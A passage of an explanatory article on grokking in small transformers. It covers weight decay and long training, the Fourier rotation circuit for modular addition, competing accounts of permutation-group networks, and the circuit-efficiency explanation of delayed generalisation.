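# Weight decay, long training and generalisation in small transformers

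## How small transformers can generalise long after fitting their training data

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every example in its training data, then trains for thousands more steps without improving on other examples before it begins to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the effect in small transformers that filled in tables of arithmetic. The name comes from a verb that Robert Heinlein invented in a science-fiction novel, meaning to understand deeply.

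Practitioners often stop training once the training loss is low or the held-out loss stops falling. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking calls both habits into question. Either could end a run before the network generalises.

### The task and the network

Most of the experiments concern modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number P, just as five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The sums form a table with P rows and P columns. An experimenter picks some of the cells at random as the training set and hides the rest as the test set. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used P = 113, which gives 12,769 cells, and trained on 30 per cent of them. Predicting the hidden cells is hard because the network receives each number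 as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. With 113 possible answers, random guessing would get fewer than one hidden cell in a hundred right.

Their network is a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its input is the string "a b =". An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information between positions, so that the list at the equals sign depends on both a and b. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows, with 512 units that each compute their own weighted sum of the incoming numbers and output zero if the sum is negative. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, or parameters.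 The parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures their overall size.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy for these tasks. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and one that puts nearly all of it on the correct answer has a loss close to zero. The training loss is the average over the training cells, and the test loss is the average over the hidden ones.

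A network can bring its training loss close to zero with either a memorising or a generalising solution. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that works like a lookup table, right in the training cells and useless elsewhere. A generalising solution implements a rule that also holds in the hidden cells. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the rule treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Even a small network has ample capacity to memorise. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers of up to 3,000 training equations with answers drawn at random from other equations, their network still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set.

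### The 2022 experiments

The tables in that study covered addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5). The transformer had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. Researchers can repeat the runs quickly on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why so many groups have studied the effect since.

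In one example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out cells barely rose until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The plateau is the period when training loss is near its minimum but test accuracy has not yet risen. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

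Most of the experiments used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Power and colleagues report in an appendix that they switched it off for the opening example, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The network with the longest delay in the founding paper therefore generalised without weight decay.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On S5, with between 25 and 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing one per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 per cent down to 25 therefore multiplies that time by roughly five to eight. The time needed to fit the training cells hardly changed over the same range, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to get shorter with less data. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves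 rose more or less together and the plateau disappeared. On one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table in the training set.

Power and colleagues also compared ways of training on S5, including different batch sizes and learning rates, several kinds of added noise, dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) and weight decay. Weight decay was especially effective, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values also helped, though less than pulling them towards zero. The team concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit these tasks.

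Because that comparison gave every method the same budget of 100,000 steps, it can't separate methods that need less data from those that only generalise sooner. With less data, the slower methods would run out of steps and so seem to need more data. Later results are mixed. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) revisits addition modulo 97 with the original code. Its networks without weight decay generalised slowly after a long period of overfitting, while all those with it generalised within 6,000 steps. At the highest weight decay, the plateau almost disappeared. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking in their one-layer transformer without some form of regularisation (weight decay or a similar restraint).

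These results may differ because Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a smaller share of the table than Power and colleagues used in the division run. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained MLPs on modular addition without weight decay. The MLPs made no progress on small training sets but began to generalise on larger ones.

### Why a flat training loss does not mean that the weights have stopped

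On a graph, the training loss during the plateau lies along the bottom axis and looks finished. Two pressures still act on the weights.

One of them comes from cross-entropy itself. Call m the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others (strictly, the log of the sum of their exponentials). Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the loss on one example as

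loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

At a margin of 5 the loss is about 0.007, at 10 about 0.00005, and at 15 about 0.0000003. The answer is correct in all three cases, and all three losses look like zero on an ordinary plot. The network can increase the margin without learning anything new. For example, doubling every entry of the unembedding matrix doubles every logit, which lowers the loss but leaves the ranking of the answers the same.

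*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the weights of a linear classifier never stop changing under plain gradient descent if a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls roughly as one over that number. The direction of the weight vector also moves towards the rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes, but far more slowly than the loss falls. The classifier can therefore keep improving long after it classifies every training example correctly.

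Prieto and colleagues found a drift similar to that of linear classifiers in MLPs and a one-layer transformer. Once training accuracy reached 100 per cent, the updates lined up strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits. Without weight decay, the logits can grow until rounding errors interfere with training. In the common 32-bit format, a margin above about 16.6 makes the loss round to exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that raises the correct logit also becomes zero. Prieto and colleagues attribute many of the runs in which networks without weight decay never generalised to this rounding. If they are right, some of the apparent evidence that weight decay is necessary reflects limited numerical precision.

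The other pressure is weight decay. Most of these experiments use an optimiser called AdamW, which changes each weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·(gradient step)

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The gradient step is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, divided by a measure of their typical size. The *AdamW* implementation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, follows this form. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced the method, leaves η out of the shrinking factor, so values of λ from different papers are not always comparable.

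Power et al. and Nanda et al. both used a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1. Weight decay then shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps and fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its size in 10,000 steps, roughly the time Nanda's networks took to generalise. Any weight that is still large by then is large because gradient updates kept rebuilding it. PyTorch's default weight decay is a hundred times weaker, so at the same learning rate a weight would take about 70,000 steps to halve.

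An older method, the L2 penalty, adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is λw. With plain gradient descent, it gives exactly the same steps as the shrinking factor above, so people often use the terms "L2 penalty" and "weight decay" interchangeably. The two methods differ under Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty term, by its typical size, so the penalty shrinks a weight less if that weight has a history of large gradients. If two weights are equal but one usually has gradients a hundred times larger, Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks that weight at about a hundredth of the rate of the other. AdamW shrinks both by the same fraction because it applies the decay without that division. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty strength can reproduce decoupled decay when the optimiser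 rescales different weights by different amounts. Theorists still tend to write weight decay as a penalty in the loss, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) does, so their mathematics describes AdamW experiments only approximately.

As the loss shrinks, the gradients shrink too, but Adam divides them by their own size, which keeps the push towards larger logits near full strength. The push fades only when the gradients become comparable to ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to the divisor. Barron and colleagues calculated that weight decay should then stop the margin growing at about log(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. They measured a margin of 17.9 in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31, using a version of cross-entropy that avoids the rounding problem. When they removed weight decay, the margins kept rising.

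Even after the margin settles, the network's weights can still move towards a solution that gives similar logits at a lower norm. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* with a task simpler than modular addition. They trained a small MLP to report whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. The network first memorised the training data, with large weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights then shrank them. Most of the weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, but test loss dropped suddenly when the last of the irrelevant connections disappeared. Training loss rose slightly before this drop because the network's probabilities became a little less accurate as its weights shrank.

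### Two claims

One claim from this work is that weight decay and long training lead networks to generalising solutions. Three competing explanations of the delay between fitting the training data and generalising disagree about what weight decay contributes. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the parts of a network that produce large logits from small weights, and that the generalising part does this better but takes longer to learn. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) and *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describe a network that fits its data quickly, then drifts under weight decay through equally well-fitting solutions towards those with a smaller norm. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to slow feature learning, in which the network first fits the data with its initial internal representations and changes them only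 later, with or without weight decay.

The second claim, which also dates from 2022, is that the resulting networks are easier to interpret, meaning that a person can work out from the weights how they compute their answers. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circular pattern, which was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most fully shown how to track a mechanism as it forms.

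However, modular addition has a neat mathematical solution that the researchers knew how to look for, so the clarity of what they found may be due more to the task than to weight decay or the delay in generalising. Regular structure also doesn't guarantee generalisation. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went back to memorising, but its embeddings still had regular, periodic patterns.

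## What one such transformer computes, and how it changes during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their one-layer transformer for P = 113 adds, then used what they had learned to analyse its training. The network trained on about 3,800 sums for 40,000 epochs, each a single step because every update used the whole training set. It fitted its training data within about 1,400 epochs, but its accuracy on the hidden cells came close to 100 per cent only after around 10,000.

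### Addition by rotation

Adding hours on a clock face means adding angles, which wrap round without an extra step. The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. At frequency 1, the numbers are in their usual order. At frequency 14, each number sits 14 places further round than the one before it, and because 113 is prime, each of the 113 numbers still has its own place. This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

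The computation at each frequency has three steps. The embedding matrix supplies the coordinates of the two input numbers on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP then turn these into the coordinates of the point at the combined angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

(The paper's outline of the algorithm misprints the first product as cos(wa)cos(wa).) Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position of every possible answer c:

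cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so the network can store them as weights and needs only a weighted sum at this stage. This sum is a cosine that equals 1 when c is the right answer and is less than 1 for every other c. The network multiplies the cosine for each of the five frequencies by a constant and adds the results to get the logit for c.

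If P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Their sum, 411.4 degrees, is the same direction as 51.4 degrees, the position of 1, so the right answer scores cos(0) = 1. Its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, are 51.4 degrees away and score 0.62. Frequency 2 doubles all these angles. The right answer scores 1 again, while 0 and 2 each score −0.22. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, so the gap between them grows from 0.38 to 1.60.

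On a single circle, 113 numbers are too close together to separate clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The five cosines peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

The products in the middle step are difficult to compute because most operations in a transformer are weighted sums, but attention can multiply. A head scales the information it moves by an attention weight that itself depends on a and b, so the head's output contains products of their sines and cosines. Two of the four heads did this, each at one frequency. The other two only enlarged the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay had kept the embeddings small and that these two heads compensated for this.

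### Four lines of evidence

Much of the evidence depends on the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. An arbitrary list needs all 56, but the columns of the embedding matrix needed only six, and the later layers used five of those. The attention weights and the MLP units also rose and fell periodically as a and b changed.

The output weights have a similarly simple structure. Multiplying the last two matrices together gives a single map from the 512 MLP units to the 113 logits. This map could produce up to 113 independent patterns of logits, but ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. The team also measured the MLP's activity along the direction that feeds the cosine pattern at frequency 14. The two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6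 sin(wa)sin(wb), close to the equal sizes and opposite signs that the trigonometric identity requires. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

Most MLP units specialise in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the unit's activity. The units for a given frequency also contributed almost only to that frequency in the output. For instance, the 44 units for frequency 14 contributed almost nothing to the logits except a cosine and a sine at that frequency.

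The remaining evidence comes from ablation, which is deleting part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the ten output directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers. The 70 per cent reduction matters little, since the network was already right almost everywhere and both losses are tiny. It matters more that the team could delete nearly all of the other components without harm.

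The four other networks trained with the same settings each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Two-layer transformers and networks for P = 53 and P = 109 also fitted the description, though not always as closely. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay had embeddings spread over many frequencies, and at the lightest dropout the cosines explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variance in the logits.

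*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products in a diffusion model that receives pictures of a and b and generates a picture of their sum. Its attention layer held the separate sines and cosines, and the layer after it held their products.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) shows a limit to the comparison with rotation. It examines how the output of the P = 113 network, with its five key frequencies, changes as an input moves smoothly between whole numbers. A true rotation would preserve small shapes, but the network distorts them and in places turns them into mirror images. This doesn't affect the network's accuracy, because the task uses only whole numbers, but it means that the imitation of rotation doesn't necessarily hold between them.

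### Before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure in several ways how far earlier versions relied on them. In doing so, they tracked a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation.

Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the terms in cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies in the logits. It measures how well the rotation circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion stops the rotation circuit from working but barely affects a lookup table, which spreads over all the frequencies, so a low excluded loss means that the network is still relying on memorised answers. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a weight matrix spreads its size over the frequencies. It is 0 if they all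 have equal shares and close to 1 if a few have nearly everything. The team also tracked the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of the parameter norm.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorises. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the key frequencies contribute little. Test loss and restricted loss stay high, and the Gini coefficient hardly changes.

Circuit formation runs from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 and takes up nearly all of the plateau. Training loss and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises because the network relies less and less on its lookup table, even for the sums it has memorised. Restricted loss and the sum of the squared weights start to fall.

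Cleanup lasts from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, and little changes afterwards. During cleanup, test loss suddenly drops, the sum of the squared weights falls steeply, and the Gini coefficient rises sharply as the frequencies outside the key set fade. Restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off.

The rotation circuit thus grows for thousands of steps before test accuracy jumps. For most of the plateau the network contains both the circuit and the lookup table. On the hidden cells, what remains of the lookup table adds arbitrary amounts to the logits and masks the circuit's contribution. When the team deleted everything but the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the intact network. The intact network improves suddenly when it loses its memorised weights.

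The steady fall in the squared weights suggests that weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose. These curves don't establish why the network ends up using the rotation circuit, and the rival explanations differ on this point.

Another practical limitation is that restricted loss depends on the key frequencies, which the team could identify only after training had finished. They suggest a version of excluded loss that avoids this problem by deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest result, but it would still work only for modular addition. They also could not predict when the jump would come. All five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times across runs.

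### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that learn the same task and have the same circular embeddings can still use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In another, they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so that the network couldn't use attention to multiply. Both networks reached full accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles. The standard transformer added by rotation, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

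The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint's angle is either half the sum of the two numbers' angles or directly opposite that, and doubling it gives the same result either way. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 205.7 degrees, and doubling that gives 411.4 degrees, which again points to 1. Finding the midpoint takes only addition. Doubling the angle takes little more than absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two MLP units can together compute an absolute value.

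The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which adds a factor to the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. Using frequency 1 alone, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the Pizza's score is low. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles to handle such pairs. The network with constant attention got 33 per cent of the sums right using only one of its circles and 91 per cent using three. The Clock network got every sum right using three.

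Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but did not work out how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the MLP as doing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with a sum of many samples. Suppose each unit responds to an angle t with the positive part of cos(t − φ), where the units' phases φ are spread round the circle, and has an output weight proportional to cos 2φ. The sum over the units then approximates an integral whose exact value is a constant times cos 2t.

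Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention set at different points between constant and fully learned. At a fixed width, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks in between may combine the two methods, and many fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the team's strict test for circles. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the team did not explain the algorithms these networks used. The team deliberately tested a wide range of designs, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary transformer departs from the Clock.

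The study also shows that a formula can fit a network's logits fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm. After isolating single circles in the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75 per cent. The evidence is stronger for the main network of Nanda and colleagues, where the fit is 95 per cent and attention heads visibly form products. However, they also counted as an example of their algorithm a network in which the cosines explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits, and a fit like that can't settle which algorithm a network uses.

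### Matrices or cosets

A sharper disagreement arose over S5, the 120 permutations of five objects. Two teams trained the same kind of small network, with a single hidden layer and no attention, to take two permutations and output the one that results from carrying out both. The teams came to different conclusions about how the network works.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate c. The score for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c is the right answer. Modular addition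 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation through w(a+b−c) is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock score.

S5 has several basic representations, and the team's main network used two of them. One assigns each permutation a four-by-four matrix. The other assigns 1 or −1, depending on whether an even or an odd number of swaps produces the permutation. Traces from these two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, which is the rank needed for sixteen matrix entries and one sign. When the team removed the part of the MLP's activity that corresponded to the four-by-four product matrix, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also found the same three phases of training as in modular addition, using their own versions of restricted and excluded loss. Over 50 runs, the networks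 learned different representations and different numbers of them, so knowing the details of one network does little to predict those of another.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of the sign. On their account, it sorts permutations into cosets. For example, sorting all 120 permutations by where they send object 1 gives five cosets of 24.

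Suppose one MLP unit tests whether the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5. The first permutation sends object 1 to some place, and the second must send whatever is in that place to place 5. The unit assigns each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number of the place where the first permutation puts object 1 and subtracts the number of the place whose contents the second permutation sends to place 5. The difference is zero exactly when the two places match. If it is positive, the unit activates, and the output weights favour permutations that do not send object 1 to place 5. A partner unit with the signs reversed handles negative differences. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, and their results together identify the combined permutation.

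Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. Over 99 per cent of the units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within those cosets. Deleting the units without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The team then tested their account by making changes to the networks whose effects it predicted. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the units reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, because the matching numbers still cancelled. Replacing each unit's output with the absolute value of its input lowered the loss, as expected if only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. They argue that an account based on matrix multiplication doesn't predict this result.

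They also explain why the earlier evidence looked convincing. The number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the traces in the matrix account, so a network that counts cosets produces similar logits to one that multiplies matrices. The patterns Chughtai and colleagues measured in the weights were real, but most of them fit both algorithms.

### Attempts to verify and reconcile the readings

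Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on S5 and found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in all of them. In the four-by-four representation there are five evenly spaced vectors, and each permutation's matrix shuffles them just as the permutation shuffles five objects. An MLP unit's response to an input depends on where that input's matrix sends one of these vectors. The response is therefore a combination of matrix entries, which is the matrix pattern. It is also the same for all permutations that send the vector to the same place, and these permutations form a coset, which gives the coset pattern.

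This also explained a puzzling result from the earlier work. S5 has two representations with four-by-four matrices, and the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 units for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

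Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of an explanation than goodness of fit or ablation. They followed *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Checking every input also proves accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then works out how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that difference.

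Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking units for some pairs of vectors. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. That doesn't refute it, since its translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic, but Wu and colleagues argue that it leaves too much open, such as how large a unit's response should be when the places don't match.

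They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and found effects in the same direction as before. Such interventions can show that an explanation is wrong, but an explanation that passes them has weaker support than it first appears. The same caution applies to the ablations in modular addition, which show that the key frequencies are necessary and sufficient but do not fully determine how the network combines them.

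McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attempt a broader unification, starting from modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits all follow one scheme, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, a number modulo 91 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number lies in both. A prime such as 113 has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues propose approximate ones. At a given frequency, an MLP unit is active when the answer falls within a certain arc of the circle. Arcs at several frequencies together single out the right answer.

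The proposal accounts for the small number of frequencies these networks use. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed for the right answer to have a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of P. By their formula, if four frequencies are picked at random for P = 113, there is at least an even chance that the right answer leads every rival by a tenth of the maximum score. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with their main settings used between three and five frequencies. In the experiments of McCracken and colleagues, which covered MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, a single wave for each input fitted most first-layer units well. For P = 66, which does have exact cosets, the networks tended to use the frequencies that correspond to those cosets.

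How much this reconciles depends on the level of detail. The Clock and the Pizza may both narrow down the answer by overlapping arcs, but only a Pizza circle fails on numbers that lie opposite each other, so predicting a network's mistakes requires knowing which one it uses. McCracken and colleagues also treat the coset findings as a refutation of the matrix account, whereas Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network. McCracken's group tested no groups between modular addition and permutations, and they can't say why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers learn a handful of frequencies when simpler ones learn about P/2.

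How researchers arrange the data can affect whether they find a clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier work had found a network using every frequency with no obvious pattern. Writing each number as a power of a suitable base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of size, the network's computation looks like a Clock.

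## The view that weight decay favours the solution needing smaller weights

For most of the plateau, the network Nanda and colleagues studied contained both a lookup table and a rotation circuit. Either could answer the training sums, so training accuracy can't explain why the rotation circuit took over. Varma and colleagues attribute this to circuit efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. They argue that the rotation circuit produces the same logits as the lookup table with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

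They treat weight decay as a penalty, so training minimises

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (parameter norm)²

Once a network has fitted its training data, the training loss pushes its weights up and weight decay pushes them down until the two balance. If the network contains two circuits, the total loss can still fall, because strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other by the same amount reduces the weight norm without changing the training logits. Training accuracy stays at 100 per cent while test accuracy rises.

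On this view, grokking requires that the task allow both a memorising and a generalising circuit, that the generalising circuit be more efficient, and that it form more slowly. Earlier work on modular addition had already identified a generalising circuit and shown that it grows throughout the plateau, but the claim about efficiency still needed evidence.

### A model with two circuits

Varma and colleagues first checked that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Their simulation replaces the generalising and memorising circuits with two fixed tables of answers. Both tables are right on the training questions. The generalising table is also right on the test questions, where the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. The logits are the sum of the two tables' outputs, and gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table.

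Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce an output of 1, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2 for the same output. Suppose also that their outputs, G and M, must add up to 10. If each circuit's norm grows in proportion to its output, the total squared norm is G² + 4M². If each norm grows only as the square root of the output, the total squared norm is G + 4M.

| G | M | Squared norm, proportional case | Squared norm, square-root case |
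|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 40 |

In the proportional case, the mix with the smallest weight penalty takes four units of output from the generalising circuit, G, for every one from M. Its penalty is smaller than that of G alone because the penalty grows with the square of each circuit's output, so moving the first unit from G to M adds 4 and removes 19. In the square-root case, a unit from M always adds four times as much penalty as a unit from G, so the network with the smallest penalty uses only G.

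The paper's appendix proves the general result for circuits that give identical logits on the training data. A circuit with norm P at an output of 1 has norm w^(1/κ) × P at an output of w. The number κ (kappa) reflects depth: in an MLP with κ layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. If κ is less than 2, the cheapest mix gives each circuit a share proportional to

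P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

In the proportional case, κ = 1, the exponent is −2, so a circuit with half the norm of another gets four times the share. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit produces all of the output. In both cases, the strength of weight decay, λ, affects the overall size of the weights but not each circuit's share of the output.

The main simulation used norms of 1 and 2 with κ = 1.2, for which the formula gives a mix of 8 to 1. To make the generalising circuit slow to form, the team wrote each circuit's strength as the product of two numbers. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. The first number started at zero for both circuits. The second started at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one, so the generalising circuit gained strength about 40,000 times more slowly at first. The simulation produced the usual grokking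 curves. The memorising circuit dominated until about step 2,500, when the generalising circuit began to grow substantially and replaced it, and the total norm fell.

The team then removed the generalising circuit's efficiency advantage by raising its norm from 1 to 4. The circuit never grew, and test loss stayed high. The memorising circuit had already brought the training loss down, and weight decay now favoured keeping it, since even the mix of circuits with the lowest weight-decay penalty would have been 8 to 1 in favour of memorising. In another run, the team restored the efficiency advantage but gave both circuits the same starting values. The generalising circuit was then at least as strong as the memorising one throughout, because it needed smaller weights and no longer developed late. Test loss fell together with training loss, without a plateau.

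The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but it builds them in by hand. Circuits in a real network form and change during training, and they may share weights, in which case the total squared norm isn't the sum of the circuits' squared norms.

### Why memorising gets dearer with more data

The simulation assumes the difference in efficiency, which Varma and colleagues derive from the size of the training set. Suppose training has found the most efficient network for a given set of examples, and then one more example is added. If the network already answers it correctly, nothing needs to change. Otherwise, training must find a different network, which can't be more efficient than the old one because it would then have been the better choice for the original examples too.

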